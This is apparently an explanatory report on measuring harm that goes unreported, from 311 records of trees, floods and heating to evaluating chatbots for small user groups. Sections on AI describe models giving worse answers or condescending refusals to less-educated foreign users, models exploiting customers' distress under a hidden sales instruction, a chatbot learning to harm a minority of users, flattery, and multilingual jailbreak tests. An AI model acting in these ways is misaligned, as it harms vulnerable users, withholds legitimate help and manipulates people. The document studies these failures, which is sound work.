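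People who write in English can also get worse answers if they seem less educated or less fluent. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly when the biographies differed only in education and country.

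| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian user. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so its drop has little to do with disadvantage. GPT-4 barely changed here, though it lost a few points for less educated users in other comparisons.

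Refusals explain part of Claude's result, because they count as wrong answers. Across both sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, and some imitated broken English.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and that RLHF may discourage a model from answering users it could mislead, but they tested neither idea. GPT-4 also went through RLHF and almost never refused, so RLHF doesn't necessarily lead to refusals. The biographies were close to caricature, and people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, though memory features can store similar details. MIT News reported the results in *Study* in February 2026, but the models tested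 were from 2024.

More recent evidence points to a smaller but more widespread gap. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate people's real writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each one-level improvement, on a four-level scale for qualities such as spelling or vocabulary, raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Moving from the bottom of one scale to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

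Some of this gap may reflect what people asked for as well as how they wrote it. One of the scales measures how fully a request develops its ideas, and a vaguer request would get a weaker answer from a human expert too. Among requests with similar meanings, most of the advantage remained, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of two people. The study looked only at first replies, so it doesn't show whether users could close the gap by asking again.

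### Neglect and exploitation in current products

Meta's chatbots are a clear case of neglect outside an experiment. They often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and Nie and colleagues found that the reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi messages. On a set of difficult cases, the chatbot answered in the wrong language 75% of the time. The engineers reduced this to 1.5% by collecting extra comparisons to correct the reward model and training the chatbot on failures from live traffic. They could find this problem because a reply in the wrong language is easy to spot, whereas wrong medical advice in fluent Hindi would be much harder to notice.

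Current models can also exploit vulnerable people when a business tells them to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, which covered 540 invented scenarios and 619,600 replies. They gave each model a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options it would not normally recommend. In one scenario, an airline customer who was short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money as a reason to take it.

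Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money problems against them in this way. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased such replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For the newest Gemini model, these gaps were 21.6 and 19.4 points. However, GPT-6.1-sol followed the instruction in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. The open models were also slightly less likely to exploit customers who admitted knowing little than those who claimed some knowledge.

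In these tests the harmful goal came from the business's instruction, whereas in Williams and colleagues' experiment it came from users' ratings. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that most of the models they tested can recognise a vulnerable person and use what she has disclosed, but they do not show that feedback taught the models to do so.

No study described here has found a deployed chatbot that learned from ratings to harm only its most vulnerable users. The closest case in a product is a flattery problem that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT, which Nie and colleagues compare to the bias they found in thumbs-up ratings. But misleading signals can lead a model to flatter users without making it treat any of them differently. To look for selective harm, a developer could compare the model's advice before and after training on user reactions, separately for users who seem vulnerable and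 those who don't, and judge the advice itself instead of its ratings.

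## How can harm that nobody reported be estimated?

A developer can judge a chatbot's advice directly to look for harm that users never rated. Cities also have potholes, floods and cold apartments that nobody reports, and statisticians have developed several ways to estimate what complaint records leave out. Some methods rely mostly on the complaint log itself, while others need census data, building records, inspections or a new survey.

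### Counting repeat reports

The method that needs the least outside data, developed by Liu and colleagues, uses repeat reports of the same incident. Once the first report shows that an incident exists, the speed of later reports shows how readily people in that area report such incidents. If later reports come quickly, the first one probably came soon after the incident began. Ecologists similarly use how often they see the same species again to estimate how many species they have missed.

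The method assumes that people report an incident independently of each other, at a steady average rate of λ reports a day. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ days. Nobody records when an incident began, so an analyst can't measure that wait directly. But if the rate is steady, the average wait for the next report is the same at any moment, and the analyst can start the clock at the first report and count the reports that follow:

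$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the number of repeat reports about incident $i$, $s_i$ is the time of its first report, and $e_i$ is the time when counting stops.

Suppose potholes in District A drew 9 repeat reports over a total of 20 observed days. The estimated rate is 0.45 reports a day, which implies an average delay of 2.2 days before the first report. In District B, 3 repeat reports over 30 days give a rate of 0.1 a day and an average delay of 10 days.

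The count must exclude each incident's first report. Every incident in the log has one, so including it would make even the area slowest to report look responsive. Counting can stop when an inspector arrives, even if many reports prompted the visit, but it can't stop just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero. Liu and colleagues stopped counting at the inspection, the repair or a fixed limit such as 100 days, whichever came first.

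The rate λ measures how fast people report incidents. To find the share they report, an analyst also needs to know how long incidents last. If each one lasts $T$ days, the chance that anyone reports it is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. With $T$ = 10, that is 99% in A and 63% in B, so 63 reported potholes in B would imply about 100 actual ones. If potholes last only 5 days, the share in B falls to 39%. Nobody observes how long an unreported pothole lasts, so estimates of missing incidents are less certain than estimates of delay.

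### Street trees in New York

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. The parks department had linked repeat reports only for the 63% of requests it inspected, so the analysis covered 81,638 incidents after data cleaning. The table shows the estimated average delay before the first report for a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
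|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The delay in Queens is about twice as long in every row because the model applies one multiplier per borough to all types of problem. The differences between rows are better evidence that the method works, since people should report a dangerous branch sooner than a root under the pavement. A simple count of incidents would have given a different picture of the neighbourhoods, because census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower estimated reporting rates.

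The estimated delays in days are less certain than the ratios between types of problem. The model estimated that 66% of incidents could receive only one report, perhaps because officials had marked the tree as already reported. Excluding these incidents raises the estimated reporting rate for the rest, which shortens the estimated delays but changes the ratios little.

In Chicago, the researchers used 949,352 requests to the city's transport and water departments. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speeds again varied widely between neighbourhoods. As in New York, reports came faster in denser areas and more slowly in areas with more Black residents, but some other demographic patterns differed.

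Storms provide a rare check on the estimates because the approximate time of the damage is known. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of its usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues took noon that day as the start of every incident first reported over the next ten days. They compared the resulting reporting delays with the ones their model predicted from earlier data. The correlation was 0.20 for individual incidents. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and compared group averages, it rose to 0.88.

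The low figure is not a serious problem, because even someone who knew the exact average wait couldn't predict when a particular passer-by would report the damage. The high figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group mixes places and types of damage. Some of the agreement may come from people everywhere reporting dangerous trees sooner, which wouldn't confirm the gaps between neighbourhoods. The test also leaves out every damaged tree that nobody reported within ten days.

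The parks department worked with the researchers to find out where time was lost between damage and repair. For the most dangerous incidents, the typical total delay was within 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Bronx residents reported quickly but waited longer for the city to act. The department was considering three changes: ranking jobs by when the problem probably began, putting more staff in areas with slow reporting, and inspecting those areas without waiting for calls. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024), a later study of the department's inspection budgets, still measured delays from the first report and described the reporting estimates as something a city could add.

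The method fails for incidents that nobody reports. Suppose half of District B's potholes are on dead-end streets and never get reported, while the other half draw 0.1 reports a day each. Only the second half appears in the log, so the analyst still estimates a 10-day delay and has no sign that the other potholes exist. A milder error occurs whenever some incidents are easier to notice than others of the same type, because the noticeable ones dominate the log and make reporting look faster than it is. The method also doesn't suit private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the people who know about them probably talk to each other rather than report independently, as strangers may do with a fallen tree.

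### Floods in places that reported nothing

Floods tend to affect neighbouring streets together, so if people report flooding in every area around one with no reports, that area probably flooded too. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, use this pattern to estimate unreported floods. Beyond the initial reports, their method needs only a map and census data, not repeat reports.

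They built a latent-variable model, meaning one that includes something nobody observes directly, in this case whether each of the 2,221 New York census tracts they studied flooded. A tract is more likely to flood if the tracts next to it do. If it floods, someone reports it with probability ψ, which depends on features such as the tract's population, income and racial makeup. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. Let $q$ be the chance of a flood judging only by the neighbouring tracts. If no report arrives, the chance becomes

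$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{q(1-\psi)}{q(1-\psi) + (1-q)}.$$

Suppose $q$, the chance of a flood before considering reports, is 50%. If nobody reports a flood, the chance that one occurred falls to 17% where residents report 80% of floods, but only to 44% where they report 20%.

The researchers fitted the model to reports from about the first four hours of Hurricane Ida in 2021, then predicted which tracts would have flood reports later that week. The model ranked a tract that later had a flood report above one that didn't 68% of the time, compared with 65% for a simpler method that used the share of neighbouring tracts with reports, and 50% for guessing.

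But a version of the model that gave every tract the same ψ predicted later reports equally well, so this test can't show whether the estimated differences in reporting are right. The researchers tested for hidden floods directly in simulations, where the model ranked tracts correctly 64% of the time. They generated the simulated floods from the model's own assumptions, so it could do worse on real ones.

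Across three storms, the estimated chance of a flood being reported was on average 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents. Residents of the 100 tracts the model chose for inspection resembled the population of unreported tracts more closely than residents of the tracts chosen by the version that assumed equal reporting. Matching that population is a reasonable fairness goal, but it doesn't show that inspectors would have found more floods.

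This method is least reliable when a whole cluster of tracts stops reporting, as might happen during a power cut. With no reports nearby, the model would give the cluster a low probability of flooding. Physical sensors could help. Qin (2026) combines sensor data with residents' reports to predict floods on individual street segments in Pittsburgh and New York.

### Cold apartments and building records

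Heating failures don't spread from one building to the next as floods do, so complaints from neighboring buildings are weaker evidence of them. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses building records instead. Its data include 1.6 million complaints about heat and hot water in New York from eight winters.

Their latent-variable model first estimates the chance $q$ that a building has a heating problem at some point in the winter. It then estimates the chance $a$ that any one household calls 311 about the problem. If a building has $u$ apartments whose tenants decide independently, the chance of at least one call is

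$$1 - (1-a)^u.$$

To distinguish buildings with few heating problems from those where problems go unreported, the model estimates $q$ and $a$ from different data. It estimates $q$ from the building's age, depth, height, basement, boiler, past alterations and whether it contains condominiums. It estimates $a$ from the neighbourhood's age mix, languages, racial makeup, rents, unemployment and voter turnout. The researchers therefore assume that the building data affect calls only by making a heating failure more or less likely, and that the neighbourhood data affect only whether people call. They found more problems in older, deeper buildings without basements and fewer in buildings with condominiums. The boiler's age made very little difference.

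The researchers could see which buildings had complaints but not which had problems. They used a procedure called expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each building without complaints had a problem. It then refits the model using those probabilities and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

For average building and neighbourhood characteristics, the fitted model gives $q$ as about 18% and $a$ as about 7.7%. The table shows what these values imply for buildings of different sizes, using the flood model's formula for hidden problems.

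| Apartments | Chance that someone reports a problem | Chance that a building with no complaints had a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 55% | 9% |
| 50 | 98% | 0.4% |

The lack of a complaint barely lowers the estimated chance of a problem from its starting value of 18% in a two-apartment house, but it almost rules out a problem in a building of 50 apartments. Boxer and colleagues therefore estimate that a larger share of problems goes unreported in areas with many small buildings.

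They also found an unusual case on Staten Island, where one small census area contains three buildings with 265 apartments in total, all reserved for older people. Residents made only 12 calls in eight winters, and the model estimated a much higher rate of unreported problems there than in the surrounding area. That estimate is a good reason to send an inspector, but it isn't evidence that the residents were cold. In the neighbourhoods of buildings with complaints, people aged 70 or over made up about 7% of residents on average, so the model had to extrapolate from those places to one where nearly everyone is old. Staff in such housing may also repair the heating when a resident asks.

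As a check, Boxer and colleagues analysed only buildings with at least one complaint. They grouped buildings that were similar in size and in how long their problems lasted, then ranked them by calls per apartment per day. Buildings ranked lower in areas with more older people, more families with children and more people with limited English. These differences were statistically clear but small. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of older residents was associated with a drop of less than one percentile point in a building's rank.

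Both analyses also linked higher rents to less reporting. The researchers suggest that tenants in expensive buildings can get help from responsive managers without calling the city. If so, some problems that the model counts as unreported were solved quickly, and an agency that inspected every building with unexpectedly few complaints would make some unnecessary visits. The model also treats every complaint as a real problem, so false complaints would lead it to overestimate a neighbourhood's heating problems.

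### A few inspections and millions of reports

A city can rely less on such assumptions if it inspects some places without waiting for complaints. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* combines 9.6 million reports with about a million inspection ratings from New York. The reports cover 139 types of problem, but the ratings cover only five: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. The city's rodent records don't show which inspections followed a complaint, so the researchers kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors visited many buildings in the same tract.

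A graph neural network is a program that learns from a network of connected points, in this case neighbouring census tracts. It predicts each tract's rating $r$ for each type of problem, then models the chance of a report as

$$P(\text{report}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha r + \theta \cdot X)}},$$

where $X$ describes the tract's residents, and $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are learned from the data. Where inspectors have rated a place, the program can compare how often different neighbourhoods report the same conditions. Where they haven't, it uses its own prediction of $r$. For the 134 types of problem with no ratings at all, it borrows the average $\alpha$ and $\theta$ from the five rated types.

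The program's predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version that learned only from reports. Most of this gain came from the inspections. For four of the five rated types, reports added little to earlier ratings. They helped only for rodents, and mainly when the researchers hid most of the ratings. The rodent result may not hold elsewhere, since the paper cites an earlier study in Washington, D.C., in which resident reports predicted rodent inspection results poorly.

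The version that used only reports predicted future reports much better, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24. An agency that chose software by how well it predicted reports would therefore have picked the version that was worse at finding bad conditions.

The researchers could test the borrowed values for unrated problems only in simulated data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports*, build their method around this kind of borrowing. They assume that residents' circumstances, such as income and education, affect reporting in much the same way for every type of problem, while the effect of the problem itself varies. In tests on parking violations and unsanitary conditions in Manhattan and abandoned properties in Newark, the method reduced the average error in the estimated number of events by up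 to 33% compared with other methods.

The method must first learn from places where someone has counted the true events. Its central assumption may also fail in cities such as Kansas City, where residents of poorer neighbourhoods may call only about the most serious problems.

### Surveys, cameras and satellites

Independent measurements are most useful when an entire group stays silent, because there are no repeat reports or neighbouring reports to learn from. Surveys work well for harm that happens in private. A national survey of crime victims showed a rise in crime against Hispanic people that police records had not shown. However, people who avoid a complaint line may also avoid an interviewer, and those who answer may misremember.

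Surveys are also expensive for small areas. If 20% of homes have a heating problem, a random sample of 100 homes gives an estimate that is usually within 8 percentage points of the truth. Sampling 100 homes in each of New York's 2,326 census tracts would take more than 230,000 interviews. Boxer and colleagues modelled complaints instead, partly because of cost and sampling errors. They also note that cities have installed sensors unevenly, so a sensor network could have coverage gaps too.

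Cameras can find public problems more cheaply. In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to look for flooding in street images and a statistical model to estimate how uncertain the results were. They identified flooded areas, affecting 113,738 people, that resident reports, flood sensors and maps of where stormwater collects had missed.

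The AI model can also miss floods. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Llama 3.2-11B Vision, on 13,485 images without extra training. Of the images the model labelled as flooded, 98% were, but it found only 74% of the flooded images. At those rates, if it flagged 100 images in this test, about 132 would actually be flooded. An analyst could use that ratio to correct a city's map only if the model missed the same share of floods everywhere. If it missed more floods on dark streets, those streets would wrongly look drier, so the benchmark problem would arise with images as it does with calls.

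Flooded images also outnumbered dry ones in that test by 2.6 to 1, whereas most photographs of city streets show no flood. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of dry images. If 1% of a city's images showed flooding, roughly one in six flagged images would show a real flood. A city would need to check a sample of its own images before relying on the results.

Satellites and aircraft can cover places where nobody calls and no car drives, so satellites were useful for checking pollution around air monitors. They can't detect a cold apartment, and they miss anything hidden from above. In *Flood Extent Mapping based on High Resolution Aerial Imagery and DEM* (2020), two simple methods found only 42% and 59% of the flooded area in one set of images, largely because trees hid the water. A method that also used ground elevation found 99%. An agency using either simple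 method would tend to underestimate flooding on tree-covered streets, regardless of who lived there.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods give conflicting results about who reports less. Liu and colleagues found faster reporting of tree problems in areas with more renters, and the graph neural network study also found more reporting there, but Agostini and colleagues found that floods were reported less in these areas. Areas with older residents reported more in the graph neural network study but less in the studies of trees and heating. People may treat these problems differently, since a homeowner has more to lose from a flood than from a damaged street tree. An agency should be cautious about using reporting rates estimated for one problem to correct records of another.

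| Method | Data needed besides reports | Main assumption | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reports (Liu and colleagues) | Links between reports of the same incident, and inspection or repair dates | People report independently and at a steady rate | Few repeat reports, or callers who know each other |
| Neighbouring reports (Agostini and colleagues) | A map and census data | Problems cluster in space, and nobody reports falsely | Large areas with no reports, especially after a power cut |
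| Building records (Boxer and colleagues) | Building and census data | Building features affect need, and neighbourhood features affect only reporting | Inspectors find working heating in the buildings the model flags |
| Inspections plus reports (*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*) | Inspections that complaints didn't trigger | Inspections are unbiased, and reporting patterns carry over to problems without ratings | Reports barely predict ratings, or reporting patterns differ between problems |
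| Surveys, cameras and satellites | New measurements, with a sample checked by hand | Any misses are equally common in every group, or the analyst can correct for the difference | Low response in some groups, or checks that find more misses in some places |

When none of these assumptions is believable, an analyst can still give a range. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* describes methods that bound an effect instead of estimating a single value, and others that calculate how inaccurate the measurements would have to be to explain a finding away. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* notes that estimating the true rate of harm in a group also requires estimating its false reports or making an assumption about them.

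A simpler approach is to work out what difference in reporting rates would change the decision. The housing office's two buildings have the same number of failures if tenants in the second are a third as likely to report one as tenants in the first. If the managers think that is plausible, the complaints alone don't justify sending three quarters of the repair visits to the first building.

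## How can an evaluation find harm in a thinly observed group?

An evaluator who doesn't trust complaint records can test a system directly, but a random sample may include hardly anyone from a thinly observed group. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users get harmful advice in 20% of their conversations, and everyone else gets good advice. The 2% matches the experiment in which a chatbot learned to harm a small minority of simulated users. If all users chat equally often, 0.4% of conversations are harmful. A random sample of 500 conversations has a 13% chance of including no harmful ones, because 0.996<sup>500</sup> is about 0.13. On average, a sample of that size includes two, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as flukes.

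Sampling from the group itself works far better. A sample of 14 of its conversations has a 96% chance of including at least one harmful one. If the evaluator samples 150 and finds no harm, she can be 95% confident that the group's harm rate is below about 2%.

### What a clean sample rules out

The 2% limit comes from the *rule of three*. If each conversation is harmful with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent conversations are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator wants the highest harm rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

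$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$.

| Sample with no harm found | Conversations from the group | Highest harm rate still possible in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random conversations | about 10 | 30% |
| 7,500 random conversations | about 150 | 2% |
| 150 conversations from the group | 150 | 2% |

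The figure in the top row is 30% because a random sample of 500 with no harm found limits the overall harm rate to 0.6%, but all of that harm could fall on 2% of users.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups defined by age or gender. The paper adds that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, so $3/n$ is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate.

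The rule also assumes that graders recognise every harmful case they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. If graders catch only a share $s$ of harmful conversations, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$. If they miss half, the limit for 150 conversations in which they found no harm rises from 2% to 4%.

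Even with good graders, an evaluation cannot reliably detect very rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much more likely a test is to find no harm at one harm rate than at double that rate. With 520 prompts, finding no harm is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the result barely helps an evaluator distinguish between those two rates.

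### Testing each group separately

*Stratified evaluation* means deciding in advance how many cases to test from each group, so that a small group gets as thorough a test as a large one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya did this with ten languages. The institutes tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests involving privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). The full set had 699 requests per language, but some languages got only part of it.

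Human annotators found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but some gaps were larger than the averages showed. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak requests in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. Privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some other languages, by as much as 14 points for one model.

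The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human annotators' grades in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The most common disagreement occurred when the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

An AI grader can be more lenient in some languages than in others, which would distort a stratified test. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI graders identical content in 23 languages. The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. With one passing score for every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 points between languages. On safety questions, one grader passed 23% of answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian. Two larger general-purpose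 models showed the same bias, with gaps of 20 and 33 points on safety.

The usual check on graders would not reveal this. Developers test whether a grader ranks the better of two answers higher, and the grader in the Ukrainian example did so 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But a grader can rank answers correctly within each language and still score one language too generously. A developer who relied on such a grader could find the least harm in the languages where its chatbot is weakest. The problem would show up if speakers of each language checked a sample of the grades.

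Someone must also decide which harms to test for. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. The institutes discussed the harm categories together, but a test translated from existing English questions could still miss a harm that mainly affects people in Kenya.

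*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that the number of groups also grows too fast to test them all. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone is over 65 or lives in a rural area, create 1,024 combinations. Testing 150 conversations from each would take 153,600 in total, and some combinations might have no users.

### Holding out a region or a language

A developer can also find out how a system might perform for people missing from its data by training it without any data from one region or language, then testing it on that region or language. For example, a city could train a pothole predictor on nine districts and test it on the tenth. A random split of the records would be easier to pass, because the training data would include streets from all ten districts. The heating model's estimate for the Staten Island housing for older people needed a check like the one on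 the tenth district.

The choice of which group to hold out of training affects what a developer can learn from the evaluation. *DEPART* (2026) compared models' scores across languages, which it sorted into five classes by how well the web represents them. Average scores for both language understanding and reasoning were higher in each better-represented class. The study didn't hold any languages out of training, but its results suggest that a developer who held out Italian would learn little about Yoruba. Holding out a language from the lowest class that the developer can test would be more informative.

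This method requires reliable answers for the held-out group. If nobody has inspected a district, a city can't check predictions there. It can hold out only districts with good records, and those may differ from the uninspected ones in ways that affect the predictions' accuracy.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

When an evaluator doesn't know which users a set of errors has in common, software can search the errors for a pattern and a person can confirm it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a program that classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. The software selected a comment, a person answered whether it belonged to a certain group, and the software used the answer to select the next one. This worked best when the software selected the comments it was least certain about. For one group, it reached 85.8%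 accuracy after 250 answers, in a dataset of 12,504 labelled comments.

Groups that share obvious words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers. Results for some groups based on readers' reactions, such as sadness, barely improved with fewer than 1,000. But people had defined all of these groups before the experiment began, so it shows only that software can find more members of a known group with relatively few answers, which is easier than discovering an unknown group.

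Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. If an evaluator compares 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level and none of them really differs, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to check such findings. An evaluator lists properties that might explain the errors, such as long questions, and divides the test examples into two sets. In the first set, she compares error rates for examples with and without each property. She then randomly shuffles the labels for each property to see how large a difference chance can produce. If the real difference is larger than chance would explain, she tests the property on the second set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

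When the researchers built a test with a known weakness, the method found it. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made errors on 65% of questions that required three table lookups to get from a project to its code and on 7.5% of those that required only one. The method confirmed no weaknesses on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

We can infer little from that result about whether the model had other weaknesses. In simulations with real gaps of 5 to 15 points, the method confirmed the gap less than 10% of the time. It reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the gap was at least 36 points. These simulations also assumed that half of the examples belonged to the affected group. A group that makes up 2% of 160 examples has about three members, and the method's filters exclude very small groups before the search begins. In one benchmark, the researchers dropped a property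 because only nine of 150 questions lacked it.

An evaluator can instead try to limit the total chance of failures that testing hasn't found yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on

$$R^{\text{unseen}} = \sum_{m\ \text{not yet seen}} \frac{N_m}{N},$$

where $N_m$ is the number of sessions with failure type $m$ and $N$ is the number of all sessions. The limit remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. But every session counts equally, so a failure that affects 20% of the conversations of 2% of users adds only 0.4 percentage points to the total. A developer could meet a strict target for unseen failures overall without finding that one.

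### Simulated users

When real users from a group are hard to recruit, evaluators often ask a language model to play them. This can help because one well-chosen conversation can reveal more than thousands of ordinary prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a testing procedure provokes harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failure to provoke harm is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts testing for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But the procedure has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If it provoked harm from 90% of both, a clean result would provide no evidence that a system was safe.

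*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, one for each combination of five psychiatric vulnerabilities and six reasons for starting a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a simulated teenager with suicidal thoughts. In the published excerpts, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 detected the risk at her first message. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a reply with a red flag at turn 11, and Grok 4.3 gave one at turn 20, so an evaluator who read only the opening exchanges would have missed both. These excerpts come from a single run, so they can't be used to rank the models.

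The researchers acknowledge that nobody had calibrated the 30 psychiatric profiles against real patients. A harmful reply to a simulated patient is a good reason to fix the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often real patients get such replies.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people. The researchers had an AI agent, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, handle tasks such as returning an order. They picked 18 tasks based on the agent's success rate with simulated customers, three at each of six rates between 0% and 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. They then recruited about 40 people for most customer groups.

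The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the first group's average almost exactly and overestimated the second group's by about 11 points. Among people aged 55 or over, the gap between the groups was 19 points, although that age range included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

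The close match for Standard American English speakers partly reflects errors that cancelled out. Across US participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulation predicted 0%, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it predicted 60%. Results also depended on which model played the customer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7 raised the agent's success rate across all 115 tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated customers were more polite than real people and asked more questions.

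### Learning from reports as they arrive

Users can also find harms that no evaluator thought to test for. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* presents a statistical test for a database of harm reports that arrive one at a time. For each group, the test checks whether the group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users. The database's administrator chooses β.

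An ordinary test would eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeated it after every report. One version of the new test avoids this by treating reports as a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Let $m$ be β times the group's share of users. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda(1-m) \ \text{ if it comes from the group, and } \ 1 - \lambda m \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

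The program adjusts the size of the bet, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1 as reports come in. If the group's true share of reports is $m$ or less, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, flagging any group whose gambler reaches $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%.

The test finds larger groups first. Suppose β is 1.5 and two groups, one with 20% of users and the other with 2%, each supply three times their expected share of reports. With the best permitted bets from the start, the test would flag the larger group after about 32 reports and the smaller one after about 470.

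The researchers applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The researchers had some benefit of hindsight, because they already knew which side effect to look for. The database of reports also depends less on patients' willingness to complain than a chatbot's feedback button does, because health professionals and manufacturers must report certain problems to it.

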